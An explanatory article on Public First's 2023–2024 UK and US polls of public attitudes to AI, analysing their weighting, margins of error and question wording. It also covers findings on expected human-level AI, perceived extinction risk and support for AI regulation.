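# Seb Wride and Public First's polls on public attitudes to AI risk

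## Who is Seb Wride, and how were Public First's AI polls carried out?

Seb Wride leads polling at Public First, a British consultancy for policy and opinion research. In 2023 and 2024, he and several colleagues published reports on what adults in the United Kingdom and the United States think about artificial intelligence (AI). They asked respondents about homework, medical diagnosis, jobs, regulation, and the chance that advanced AI drives humanity to extinction within a hundred years.

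Wride came to polling from psychology. He took an MPhil in psychological research, and his work on music preference and personality appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2022. He has led Public First's polling team since 2019, with projects in more than 30 countries on subjects such as net zero, research funding and mental health during the pandemic. Public First's staff page, *Seb Wride*, lists him as Director of Polling, but a nearly identical biography, also titled *Seb Wride*, on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, lists him as Partner. Neither page is dated, but both mention the 2022 paper, so both are from that year or later. The ITIF page is probably newer, since partner is the more senior title.

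The AI reports are joint work. Jonathan Dupont is the first author of all of them, and Wride's name appears on each.

Public First's *Insights*, a running list of the firm's work, includes polls for Save the Children and the Sutton Trust, impact studies on Google, Uber and Meta, and research on data centres that it shared with the chipmaker NVIDIA. It also includes polling for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks. So some of the firm's clients have a stake in AI doing well, and at least one worries about it. Public First belongs to the British Polling Council, whose members agree to publish the questions and tables behind their public polls. This matters more than the client list, because anyone can check the 2023 AI figures against the exact wording.

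### The surveys

| Survey | Fieldwork | Adults polled | Report authors | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK 2023 | 8–14 March 2023 | 2,003 | Dupont, Wride, Ali | none named |
| US 2023 | 8–19 March 2023 | 2,052 | Dupont, Wride, Ali, Wilson | none named |
| US 2024 | May 2024 (one poll: 1–3 May) | over 2,000; published tables cover 1,007 | Dupont, Ali, Price, Wride, Baron | Center for Data Innovation |
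| UK 2024 | spring 2024 (one poll: 2–8 May) | over 2,000; published tables cover 1,010 | Dupont, Ali, Price, Wride, Baron | Center for Data Innovation |
| US 2025 | 2025 | US adults | Public First (slides) | ITIF, as publisher |
| The POLITICO Poll | later | US adults | – | POLITICO |

In February 2022, Public First (2022) polled 2,011 UK adults about future technology, with Wride as the contact for questions. The first full AI survey came a year later. Its British results appear in *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023), and its US results in a report of the same title (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023). Fieldwork in Britain ended on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, and fieldwork in both countries was over before that month's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Respondents had heard of ChatGPT, but the public argument about AI risk had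 barely started.

The American tables, Public First (2023), cover 164 numbered items, beginning with a ten-item personality questionnaire. Early on, the pollsters asked how familiar people were with AI, cryptocurrency, neural nets and "Panagosha". The last seems to be an invented word, which pollsters sometimes include to see how many people claim to know something that does not exist. If the tables follow the order of the questionnaire, the question about extinction came almost at the end, after a long run of items on killer drones, robot soldiers and nuclear war. Those items could have made people gloomier, and some may have been tired by then.

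The 2023 reports contain some errors. The US summary repeats the British figures for people who want AI banned in exams (63%) and for homework (41%), while the body of the same report gives 55% and 36%. The US methodology note also lists "social grade", a British classification by occupation, as a weighting variable, where the tables list race, education and state. The team seems to have adapted the American report from the British one and missed a few lines. *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Murphy, 2023), which announced the tables, gives the US sample as 2,053 instead of 2,052, a negligible difference. Where the report and the tables disagree, the tables are the safer source.

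*What does the public think about AI?* has separate US and British editions. The US edition (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) came out in May with a foreword by Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF. The British edition has two versions, a PDF from June (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) and a web page dated July (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024). The PDF lists Michela Arena as an author in place of Vinous Ali. A few figures also differ between the two British versions. For instance, the share of adults optimistic about technology is 56% in the PDF and 53% on the web page.

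Both 2024 reports draw on four polls across the two countries, but neither gives a sample size. Press releases from the partner, ITIF, do give them. *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024) reports "over 2,000 U.S. adults", and *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* reports over 2,000 in the UK. But the tables that Murphy (2024) released that August in *New Polling on attitudes towards AI in the UK and US* cover only 1,010 people in Britain and 1,007 in America, from polls that "helped to support" the findings. There were probably two polls of about 1,000 people in each country, with public tables for only one of the two, though this is an inference from the sample sizes. Dupont and colleagues write only of "our polling", so it is unclear which poll produced which result, and any given 2024 figure may rest on about 1,000 people.

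The Center for Data Innovation is not neutral either. ITIF's stated mission is to promote policies that "accelerate innovation", and in the US foreword Castro complains that the media regularly vilify AI companies and hopes that public support will follow as people use the technology. No one has shown that this shaped the questions, and several results, such as those on superintelligence, were unflattering to the industry. The Center's leanings show more clearly in its choice of which findings to put first in its press releases.

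### Weighting

No sample matches the population exactly, so Public First adjusts how much each person's answers count, using a method called iterative proportional fitting, or "raking". The firm still used this method in January 2026, when *New polling for Tools for Humanity* (Bezalel, 2026) reported a survey of 2,004 UK adults for that technology company.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people answer a survey. Half are under 45 and half are graduates, compared with 40% and 35% of the population.

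| Group | People in sample | After matching age | After matching education | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, graduate | 30 | 24 | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| Under 45, non-graduate | 20 | 16 | 20 | 21.5 |
| 45 or over, graduate | 20 | 24 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| 45 or over, non-graduate | 30 | 36 | 45 | 43.5 |

The pollster starts with age, multiplying everyone under 45 by 0.8 and everyone older by 1.2. Age is now right, but graduates make up 48 of the 100 when they should be 35. So the pollster scales graduates down (by 35/48) and non-graduates up (by 65/52). This corrects education but makes age slightly wrong again, since the under-45s have dropped to 37.5. Repeating the two steps shrinks the errors each time, until both traits match. In the end, each young graduate counts as about 0.6 of a person and each older non-graduate as about 1.4. If all the young graduates said yes to a question and nobody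 else did, the headline figure would be 18.5% instead of the unweighted 30%.

Public First weighted its 2023 British survey by raking on region, social grade, and "interlocked" age and gender. Interlocking means that the weighted sample must have the right number of, say, women aged 25 to 34, not just the right number of women and the right number of people that age. Some of the American adjustments were large. The 134 Hispanic respondents counted as 378, or nearly three people each.

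Raking corrects a sample only on the traits it uses, and Public First did not include party. After weighting, the 2023 US sample had 854 Democrats and 592 Republicans, a wider gap than in the raw data (787 to 632), although Republicans had won more votes than Democrats in the House elections four months earlier. This Democratic lean affects the results only on questions where the parties disagreed, such as whether to slow AI development.

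### How far off could a figure be?

Even a perfectly random sample misses the true figure by a little, because a different 2,000 people would have given slightly different answers. The usual formula for this sampling error, at the 95% level, is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. In the UK survey of 2023, 21% put the chance of extinction from AI at one in ten or more. With p = 0.21 and n = 2,003, the term under the root is 0.1659 / 2,003, or about 0.0000828. Its square root is 0.0091, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The true figure would then probably lie between about 19% and 23%.

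The margin of error grows as the base, the group from which pollsters calculate a percentage, gets smaller. For a result near 50%, the margin is about 2 points with 2,000 people and 3 points with 1,000, which is why the confusion over the 2024 samples matters. For the 134 Hispanic Americans, it is more than 8 points.

All of these margins are too small, for two reasons. The first is weighting, which makes a survey behave as if it had fewer respondents when a few people count for a lot. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a standard approximation for this effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Applied to the published ethnic totals alone, it cuts the American sample from 2,052 to an effective size of about 1,640, and the weights for age, education and state can only lower that further. The margin on a 50% result therefore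 rises from 2.2 points to at least 2.4. Other pollsters publish wider margins than the simple formula gives. YouGov (2024), for example, reported ±3.9 points for an AI poll of 1,073 Americans, where the formula gives ±3.0, most likely because YouGov allowed for weighting.

The other reason, which is harder to quantify, is that the formula assumes that everyone in the country had a known chance of selection. Public First surveyed people online, and members of online panels have usually signed up to answer surveys. By contrast, NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a British study from November 2024, used a probability-based panel, in which researchers choose whom to invite at random. The difference may be modest for most topics, but it could matter more for AI, because people who regularly answer online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology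 than other people. About a third of respondents in both countries said they had used ChatGPT, less than four months after its release. That could be right, but an online panel would tend to inflate this kind of figure, and raking on age and region does not add people who are rarely online.

### How the questions were put

Public First used several question formats, and a percentage from one of them means something different from the same percentage in another.

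Many of the questions, including those on how AI makes people feel and who should decide what it may do, let respondents tick every answer that applied. The resulting figures tend to be too low. In a footnote to the 2023 UK report, on a question about AI's current abilities, Dupont and colleagues write that such questions are "biased downwards" because respondents do not always select everything they agree with. An unticked box may mean "no" or "not sure", or that the person skimmed past it or had stopped reading.

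When Public First asked about the most important benefits and risks of advanced AI, respondents could choose up to three. Someone with five worries had to leave out two, and the share choosing each risk depended on what else was on the list. The figures therefore reflect people's priorities rather than the total share who worry about each risk. For example, 44% of respondents in the US survey picked unemployment as a leading risk, but 53% expected AI to increase unemployment when asked about it directly.

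In the 2023 surveys, respondents rated policies from 1 ("very bad idea") to 7 ("very good idea"). Public First counted 5, 6 and 7 as support, so the 50% of Americans in favour of a new AI regulator includes 15% who chose 5, 13% who chose 6 and 22% who chose 7. Counting only 6 and 7, which would also have been valid, would have put support at 35%.

In 2024 the team replaced the scale with three answers: the policy should happen now, it was unnecessary for now but might be needed later, or it was a bad idea. The middle answer gives undecided people an option and probably reduces both support and opposition. A change in support for a policy between the two years may therefore be due to the change in the question.

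The 2024 surveys also asked people to choose whether their country should stay at the technological frontier by developing AI rapidly, or develop it responsibly, "even if this means slowing down" and letting countries like China take the lead. People who wanted both speed and care had no way to say so except by answering "don't know", which 18% chose in Britain. This forced choice is good at showing what people would give up, which a list of popular policies cannot show. But each option combines several ideas, so the result cannot show how far people were swayed by the appeal of the word "responsibly" or by dislike of losing to China.

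## When do people expect human-level AI, and how many think it could cause extinction?

In March 2023, the median answer among UK adults who gave a date was that an AI as smart as a human would arrive in the 2030s. Researchers call AI that matches humans across all kinds of thinking artificial general intelligence (AGI). About half of UK adults (49%) expected it by the end of that decade, which seems to include the 21% who thought it already existed. Dupont and colleagues note that the public's date was close to that of a leading prediction market, and much earlier than the 2059 that AI experts had given in a recent survey.

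Human-level AI seemed more remote to people before ChatGPT. In February 2022, Public First showed UK adults a list of 14 possible developments, and 22% ticked human-level AI as likely in their lifetime, compared with 39% for widely available self-driving cars. Another 20% thought human-level AI unlikely within a century. Tick-list questions tend to produce low figures, so opinion probably moved less over the following year than it appears from these figures.

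The 2023 American report is inconsistent about when people expect human-level AI. In the summary, Dupont and colleagues put the typical date at 2023–2029 and the share who thought it already existed at 28%, but later they give 2030–2039 and 21%. In Public First's tables, 28% of Americans chose "already happened", 14% chose 2023–2029, 14% the 2030s, 7% the 2040s and 10% some later date, while 9% said never and 17% did not know. So 28% is correct, and 21% is the British figure, which the team left in a passage reused from the UK report.

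The typical forecast depends on whether the don't-knows are counted. Excluding them leaves about 83 of every 100 people, of whom 42, just over half, answered 2029 or earlier. The summary's "typical" forecast of 2023–2029 is therefore correct, but the margin is so small that rounding could change the result. It is also an odd description, because two-thirds of those 42 people thought human-level AI already existed. That belief explains the whole gap between the two countries, since more Americans held it, while about 28% of people in each country named a date between 2023 and 2039.

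### What did people mean by "as smart as a human"?

Public First did not define human-level AI. It asked respondents afterwards what an AI would have to do to qualify, and let them tick several answers. The most common answer in Britain was feeling emotions (49% in 2023 and 50% in 2024). In 2023, 46% chose holding a conversation, 44% creativity and 37% discovering a new scientific idea.

These are very different standards. ChatGPT could already hold a conversation in March 2023, so anyone using that test could reasonably say that human-level AI had arrived. Someone who required emotions was asking for something that no exam or benchmark would reveal, and only 5% of UK adults believed that the most advanced AI could feel pain, compared with 70% for a goldfish. The median therefore mixes forecasts of different events, and its agreement with the prediction market may be partly a coincidence.

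Among Americans, women were more likely than men to think human-level AI already existed (32% to 24%), and people without a degree were more likely to think so than graduates (30% to 23%). Those who held this view do not seem to be well-informed enthusiasts, and many may have meant only that computers now seem very clever.

A year later, Dupont and colleagues found almost no change in Britain, with 47% expecting human-level AI by the end of the 2030s and 20% thinking it already existed. Both differences are well within sampling error. This stability is surprising because the share who thought AI was developing faster than they had expected rose from 38% to 54% over the same period, which would normally lead people to bring their forecasts forward. Perhaps many respondents simply meant "fairly soon" when they chose the 2030s.

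In 2024 Public First also asked when AI would be at least ten times as intelligent as a human. According to the report's summary, 39% expected this by the end of the 2040s. The main text gives the share as "around half the public", possibly because that figure excludes don't-knows. Intelligence has no accepted unit of measurement, so the answers are best read as predictions of when AI will be a lot smarter than a human.

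### The extinction question

Near the end of the 2023 survey, Public First asked people what they thought the overall risk was that an advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct in the next hundred years. Respondents could choose one of six odds or "Don't know". These are the American results, with a second column recalculated for the 72% who gave an opinion.

| Answer | All US adults | Those with an opinion |
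|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 17% |
| 1 in 2 | 7% | 10% |
| Over 1 in 2 | 7% | 10% |
| Don't know | 28% | – |
| Total for 1 in 10 or more | 26% | 36% |

The answer options affect the result. Nobody could answer "zero", so people who thought extinction by AI impossible had to choose 1 in 10,000 or "Don't know". There was also no option between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, so someone who thought the chance was about 5% had to choose 1% or 10%, and only 10% counts towards the headline figure.

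Dupont and colleagues report that 21% of British respondents put the risk at 1 in 10 or more. Excluding the roughly 22% who did not know, the share is 27%. The report's equivalent US figures are 19% (which the summary calls "just over a quarter") and 26%.

The two American figures are wrong. The table shows that 26% is the share of all adults and 36% is the share of those with an opinion. The team may have arrived at 19% by leaving out one of the two answers that were each chosen by 7% of people, or by mistaking 26% for a share of those with an opinion and scaling it down to the full sample (0.26 × 0.72 = 0.19). Either way, the report understates how many Americans saw a substantial risk.

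The British figures may have the same problem. Dupont and colleagues do not break them down by answer, but they write that around half of those with an opinion put the risk below 1 in 100. If 27% of that group put it at 1 in 10 or more, nearly a quarter must have chosen the only other answer, 1 in 100, compared with 15% in the US. "Around half" is imprecise, so this is only weak evidence of an error. But if the same error did occur, the true British share would be several points above 21%.

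For a claim about how many people hold a belief, the full sample is a safer base than the sample without the don't-knows. Leaving them out assumes that they would have split like everyone else, which is doubtful for such an unusual question. They also differed from other respondents in sex and age. In the US, 34% of women did not know, compared with 22% of men, and 38% of people aged 45 to 64 did not know, compared with 16% of those aged 25 to 34.

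On that base, 38% of Americans aged 25 to 34 put the risk at 1 in 10 or more, compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over. Party made almost no difference (27% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans), so the sample's Democratic lean hardly affects this result. The figure was 26% for both graduates and non-graduates.

Public First then asked those who had put the risk below 1 in 100 for their reasons, and again they could tick several. In the US, 765 people answered:

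| Reason for a low estimate | Share |
|---|---|
| Other things, such as climate change or nuclear war, are more likely to destroy civilisation | 53% |
| It sounds like science fiction | 39% |
| AI would not be able to defeat human civilisation | 34% |
| AI would not want to | 28% |
| It sounds weird | 16% |
| Advanced AI will not exist within a hundred years | 9% |
| Chose the answer by mistake | 4% |

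In Britain, 61% gave the first reason and 12% said that advanced AI would not be developed in time. Dupont and colleagues call these answers "not necessarily reassuring", which seems fair. The most popular reason is weak, because a high risk of nuclear war does not make the risk from AI low. The second is about how the idea sounds. Some replies did address the risk itself, by saying what AI could do or would want to do, but each came from about a third of the group or less.

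The poll had no such follow-up for the 14% of Americans who put the risk at 1 in 2 or higher, so they could not explain their answer or say that they had clicked the wrong box. It would have been useful to know how many had a scenario in mind.

### AI beside other dangers

To answer the extinction question, people had to put a number on something most of them had probably never tried to estimate. Other survey questions were less demanding, such as how worried people were about various dangers over the next fifty years, and which of those dangers carried a "real risk" of a breakdown in civilisation. Here "worried" combines "very" and "somewhat" worried.

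| Danger | Worried, UK | Worried, US | Real risk of breakdown, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major international war | 83% | 79% | 56% |
| Nuclear war | 79% | 77% | 66% |
| Terrorism | 78% | 78% | 44% |
| Climate change | 77% | 66% | 47% |
| Global pandemic | – | 71% | 50% |
| AI | 49% | 56% | 28% |
| Asteroid strike | – | 43% | 29% |

British adults were split almost evenly on AI, with 49% worried and 46% not. Just 20% saw a real risk that it would cause civilisation to break down, the lowest figure for any danger listed. In the US, more people worried about AI than about asteroids, but the same share saw a real risk of each causing a breakdown. Many of the people worried about AI must therefore have had lesser harms in mind. Answers to a question about AI's leading risks suggest which ones. Asked to pick up to three, 49% of UK adults chose unemployment, 39% chose dangerous military robots, and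 29% chose an AI trying to take over or destroy human civilisation, the same share as chose online misinformation. In the US, 30% chose an AI takeover.

Near this result in the American tables is a question on the most important potential *benefits* of advanced AI, but the answers are the same list of risks, and 17% of respondents appear to have chosen an AI takeover. The table may be mislabelled. If people did see that list, some will have guessed what the pollsters meant and others will have clicked without reading closely. Either way, it is a reason not to put much weight on any single answer in a survey this long.

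Public First concluded that a "significant proportion" of the public was "starting to take seriously" the potential catastrophic risks. The results support the claim of a "significant proportion". On every measure of catastrophe, between a fifth and about 30% of people in each country chose the alarming answer, which is a lot of people even if a few of them misread the question.

The claim that people take the risk of extinction from AI seriously is harder to defend. Respondents had just answered questions about killer drones and nuclear war, and people mention AI much less often when unprompted. Rethink Priorities (2024) estimated that 9% of British adults would name it among the three most likely causes of extinction. Some respondents' answers also seem inconsistent. In the US, 26% gave AI at least a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out humanity, but only 23% thought it would make us less safe.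 Some people must therefore have given the first answer without the second, which suggests they hadn't thought the matter through. In Britain, more people expected advanced AI to make society safer (32%) than less safe (18%).

A single survey cannot show a trend, so it cannot support the word "starting". YouGov (2023) offers some outside support. It had tracked the question for six years when it found a sudden ten-point rise in the share of people who regard AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. But YouGov published this after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk had made headlines, so much of the rise may have come after Public First's fieldwork in March. The 2023 surveys do show that a sizeable minority, when prompted, would not dismiss the idea.

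### Did fear of extinction grow by 2024?

In 2024 Public First asked UK adults to suppose that a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than any human, was developed within thirty years, and to rate the likelihood of various consequences. New weapons ranked highest, with 70% considering them likely, and 38% thought it likely that the AI would actively seek to destroy human civilisation. Fewer expected a radical acceleration of economic growth (27%) or an end to war (16%). More people thought building a superintelligence was a bad idea than a good one.

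Dupont and colleagues also report that 24% of UK adults saw a greater than 10% chance of a superintelligence causing human extinction in the next hundred years, compared with roughly 34% for climate change and 14% for an asteroid strike. The 24% and 38% figures can both be true, because the 38% were assuming that a superintelligence exists, and it could try to destroy civilisation without succeeding. For example, someone might give it a 50% chance of being built, a 60% chance of then turning hostile and a 30% chance of then succeeding, which is a 9% chance overall, just under the threshold.

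At first sight, 24% looks like a rise from the 21% of 2023. Whether three points is more than chance depends on the size of both samples:

margin of error for a change = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂ )

For 2023, p₁ is 0.21 and n₁ is 2,003. The size of the 2024 sample is less certain. If the question was in the poll of 1,010 people whose tables Murphy released, the margin is 3.2 points, and the three-point change falls just inside it. With about 2,000 people, the margin is 2.6 points, and the change falls just outside it. Weighting would widen that margin, to 2.9 points if it reduced the precision of both samples as much as the ethnic weights alone reduced that of the American one. The published percentages are also rounded, so the unrounded change could be anywhere from two to four points. The result is borderline even with the larger sample.

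A bigger problem is that the two figures measure different things. In 2023 people judged "an advanced AI", and in 2024 "a superintelligence", which sounds more dangerous and may well be. The threshold also changed, from at least 10% to "greater than 10%". If the new wording is literal and the answer options stayed the same, the 24% excludes everyone who chose exactly 1 in 10, and the real increase could be large. But the wording may equally be loose.

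The change since 2023 also depends on which base is used. The 24% is described as a share of UK adults, so the natural comparison is with the 21% from 2023. Compared with the other 2023 figure, 27% of those with an opinion, it would be a fall of three points. The same fall would appear if the British 21% has the same mistake as the American figure. Because the starting point is so uncertain, the surveys give no good grounds for saying that fear of extinction rose or fell between 2023 and 2024.

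## Do people want AI regulated, slowed down or banned?

In March 2023, 62% of UK adults and 50% of Americans supported a new government agency to regulate AI models. Only 20% of UK adults and 24% of Americans supported a ban on new AI research. Regulation sets rules for how companies build or use AI and may not delay them, while a ban stops the work with no end date. Slowing development or pausing it for a fixed period falls between the two. Someone can consistently support one of these four policies and oppose the other three.

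| Share in favour | UK 2023 | US 2023 | UK 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI regulator | 62% | 50% | – |
| Slower development | – | 33% | 40% |
| Temporary pause | – | – | – |
| Ban on new AI research | 20% | 24% | 17% ("now") |

### The policies of 2023

Public First asked Americans to rate five policies. The table below counts scores of 5, 6 and 7 as support, as the firm did for the regulator, and 1, 2 and 3 as opposition. The percentages are sums of rounded figures, so they may be off by a point.

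| Policy (US, 2023) | Support | Middle score | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New regulator for AI models | 50% | 14% | 23% | 13% |
| New tax on the use of AI models | 33% | 16% | 35% | 17% |
| More government funding of AI research | 31% | 18% | 41% | 10% |
| More use of AI in the school curriculum | 31% | 16% | 43% | 10% |
| Ban on new AI research | 24% | 16% | 48% | 13% |

The regulator was the only proposal that more people supported than opposed. In Britain, Dupont and colleagues report 42% support for more research funding, well above the American figure. They do not say which scores they counted as support in Britain, but they probably used the same three.

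The British question compared the new agency to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and the American one to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both agencies decide whether companies may sell a new medicine, so some respondents may have imagined a body that approves each AI model before release, though the actual wording, to "regulate the use of new AI models", is vaguer. The twelve-point gap between the countries could come from how people feel about these particular agencies, or about government in general.

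Asked who should decide what people may do with AI, respondents in both countries most often chose national governments, regulators and the legal system. Fewer chose the system's developers (21% in Britain and 26% in the US) or its user (16% and 23%). More than half in each country (57% in Britain and 55% in the US) also thought governments should try to prevent AI from taking human jobs. In the US, more people supported this than supported the regulator.

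Many people were also willing to restrict uses of AI that are not dangerous. In Britain, 81% agreed that people should not be allowed to use an AI to help them build a bomb, but only 25% thought they should be allowed to ask one for arguments in support of communism. A regulator that blocked such requests would be censoring political argument, which most supporters of an MHRA for AI presumably did not intend.

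Opinion was more divided on training data. Among British respondents, 37% thought AI companies should always need explicit permission from the creators of text and images, 21% would let companies use any work whose creator had not opted out, and 20% would let them use anything publicly available.

### Did every group support a regulator?

In the American report, Dupont and colleagues write that they saw "majority support across every demographic we tested". This is almost impossible when total support is 50%, because any group well above half needs another below half to offset it. The tables confirm that not every group had majority support.

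| Group (US, 2023) | Support for a regulator | Among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 54% | 61% |
| Women | 46% | 53% |
| Aged 18–24 | 45% | 52% |
| Aged 25–34 | 57% | 61% |
| Graduates | 58% | 64% |
| Non-graduates | 46% | 53% |
| Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| Independents | 47% | 54% |
| Republicans | 45% | 52% |

Support was below half among women, independents, Republicans, people without a degree and four of the six age groups. Leaving out the don't-knows makes the claim true for every group in Public First's tables except the 55 people of mixed or other ethnicity, who are too few to tell us much. The team may have left out the don't-knows without saying so, or it may have carried the sentence over from the British report, which has an almost identical one. The claim is much more plausible there, since overall support was 62%.

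Supporters still outnumbered opponents in all the groups listed above, even among Republicans (45% to 28%). The sample's Democratic lean makes little difference to overall support. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, 131 of the weighted Democrats would have been Republicans, and support would have been about 0.9 points lower (131 × (0.59 − 0.45) / 2,052).

Among Americans aged 25 to 34, 33% supported a ban on new AI research, compared with 13% of those aged 65 or over. But the younger group was also keener on spending public money on AI research (42% to 25%), and its support for all five policies was above average, while the older group's was below. Part of the gap may be due to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to approve of whatever a pollster proposes, so the 33% doesn't show that young Americans have turned against AI.

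### What did people in Britain want done in 2024?

In 2024 people could answer "now", "later" or "bad idea", and Dupont and colleagues list the ten policies with the most support for acting now:

| Policy (UK, 2024) | Should happen now |
|---|---|
| Require clear marking of AI-generated content | 76% |
| Make AI companies legally liable for harm from their technology | 70% |
| Require companies to disclose details of their models, such as training data and safety testing | 68% |
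| Create an intergovernmental body to monitor AI safety and security | 68% |
| Ban exports of advanced AI to hostile governments | 65% |
| Keep track of data centres and advanced chips that could be used to develop advanced AI | 63% |
| Hold regular global conferences with governments and companies | 61% |
| Ban AI-generated content in political campaigns | 57% |
| Strengthen the safety net for workers affected by AI | 57% |
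| Offer government-sponsored retraining | 56% |

Labelling and liability are easy to support because they deal with familiar problems and the costs appear to fall on companies. The 63% figure for data centres and chips is more surprising. Developers need huge numbers of chips to train the largest models, so a government that knows where the chips are has a way to enforce other limits. But only 31% of UK adults were confident that they could explain how modern AI models work, so it's unlikely that all of these supporters had this reasoning in mind. Many were probably just agreeing that someone should monitor AI.

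But 56% agreed that the country should move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. If the same people answered both questions, at least 32% wanted both mandatory labelling now and caution about new laws (76 + 56 − 100). Someone can consistently hold both views by wanting one simple rule soon and a slow approach to the rest. Still, the overlap suggests that support for some of these policies was not firm, and that a good argument about side effects might reduce it.

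In 2024, banning new research was the only policy that more people called a bad idea (40%) than wanted immediately (17%). The other 43% either thought a ban might be needed later or did not know. Dupont and colleagues add that around half the population was open to a ban being necessary at some point. If that half includes the 17%, about a third of UK adults chose "later". The question format had changed since 2023, so the 17% is not evidence that support fell from that year's 20%.

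### Slowing down, pausing and superintelligence

In 2023, Public First asked Americans about the pace of AI development. The question came immediately after one about AI's risks, which may have made slowing down more appealing. Even so, 39% wanted development to continue at around the same pace, 33% wanted it slower and 11% wanted it faster, while 16% did not know.

Republicans were less keen than Democrats on a new agency to regulate AI, but more of them wanted to slow AI down (43%, compared with 29% of Democrats). This may be because Republicans tend to distrust federal agencies whatever the subject. Support for a research ban was 25% in both parties.

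In Britain in 2024, 40% of respondents wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, 35% wanted to keep the current pace and 10% wanted to speed it up. Dupont and colleagues present these as views about superintelligence, but the wording they print refers to "advanced AI", a much broader category. Their reports give no British figure for 2023, so it is unclear whether support for slowing down had grown.

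When the same survey asked directly about superintelligence, 21% of UK adults said that trying to create one was a good idea, 51% said it was a bad idea, and 60% called it dangerous. These figures, and those on pace, come from the PDF because the web version may display them as 0%. Forty percent had not known that leading AI labs were trying to build a superintelligence, so many respondents were judging a project they had only just heard of.

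Three times as many UK adults thought building a superintelligence was a bad idea (51%) as wanted an immediate ban on AI research (17%). If the same people answered both questions, at least a third thought superintelligence was a bad idea but did not want to stop AI research now. These views are consistent, because a research ban would also stop work that many respondents liked, such as medical diagnosis. A ban on superintelligence alone would be the more relevant policy, but the report has no result for that.

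There is no result for a temporary pause either. A pause became a prominent proposal on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Public First had finished its fieldwork eight days earlier in Britain and three days earlier in the US, so respondents had not seen the letter. Murphy released the tables on 30 March, during the argument about the letter, but the 20% and 24% do not measure support for it, because it asked for something much narrower than an end to all new AI research.

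The American tables contain no question about a pause. Dupont and colleagues (2024) say their policy list included "a pause on new research", but they only give a result for the ban, and they may have used "pause" and "ban" for the same item. If so, the 17% is hard to interpret, since a pause would probably attract more support than a ban.

### Safety or staying ahead of China?

Dupont and colleagues suspected that people "instinctively support more regulation" and wanted to know whether they would still do so if it had a real downside. So they gave UK adults a forced choice, in which 39% wanted the country to stay at the technological frontier and 43% preferred responsible development, even if China took the lead.

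The lead of four points is probably too small to mean anything. Since both shares come from the same sample, the margin of error on the gap between them is

margin of error for a lead = 1.96 × √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n )

The 95% margin of error for the difference between 43% and 39% is 5.6 points in a sample of 1,010 and 4.0 points in a sample of 2,000, before any allowance for weighting. The country was about evenly split, and according to Dupont and colleagues the split ran across demographic groups and political parties.

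Another imbalance is that the question gave a drawback only for the responsible option, which may have offset the appeal of the word "responsibly". The frontier option didn't mention accidents or weaker safeguards, so people could choose it without giving anything up. A question that gave a drawback for both options would have been a fairer test.

The team also showed respondents arguments for each side, which they found about equally persuasive, and asked them to explain their choice. Those who chose the frontier mostly worried about falling behind economically or depending on rivals. "China is far too powerful as it is!" wrote a woman of 76. People on the other side had a wider range of worries. One thought that "developing too fast means more mistakes", while another's reason had little to do with AI safety: the country had more important issues to deal with. The British comments in the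 web version include one, apparently left over from the American edition, from a man who wants the United States to lead.

### The POLITICO Poll

By 2026 Public First was asking Americans similar questions for The POLITICO Poll. In an April survey, 44% said AI was developing too quickly, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), an article on AI and cryptocurrency money in the midterm elections. Guavy's *Public Skepticism of AI and Crypto May Pose Challenge for Tech-Backed Candidates*, an AI-written news summary, gives the dates as 11 to 14 April and the sample as 2,035 US adults.

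Among people who voted in the 2024 election, 49% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 46% of Trump's thought AI was developing too quickly. Both figures are above the national one, so people who voted for neither must have been less likely to think so. The poll does not show the large party gap of 2023, when Republicans were much keener to slow AI down. That may reflect a real change, with a Republican president now promoting the technology, but the comparison is rough. The earlier survey recorded party affiliation, not past votes, and asked what should happen, not how the pace felt. Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to act. Other pollsters also found unease about the pace later in the year. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports the figure in its title, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a preference for slowing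 development but not stopping it.

Two-thirds of respondents to the April survey wanted lawmakers either to impose strict regulations on AI or to set broad principles for it. Counting both answers as support for regulation is generous, because an industry that dislikes strict rules might be happy with broad principles. Respondents' choices between hypothetical candidates are a better sign of what they wanted. POLITICO reports that they were much less likely to pick a candidate backed by a group seeking looser AI rules than one backed by a group seeking tighter ones.

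A separate POLITICO article on Republican divisions over AI, *Poll* (2026), reports that only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three-quarters wanted strict rules or broad principles. Trump voters were evenly divided, at 42% each, on whether the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. These figures probably come from the same April survey, since the question on regulation matches.

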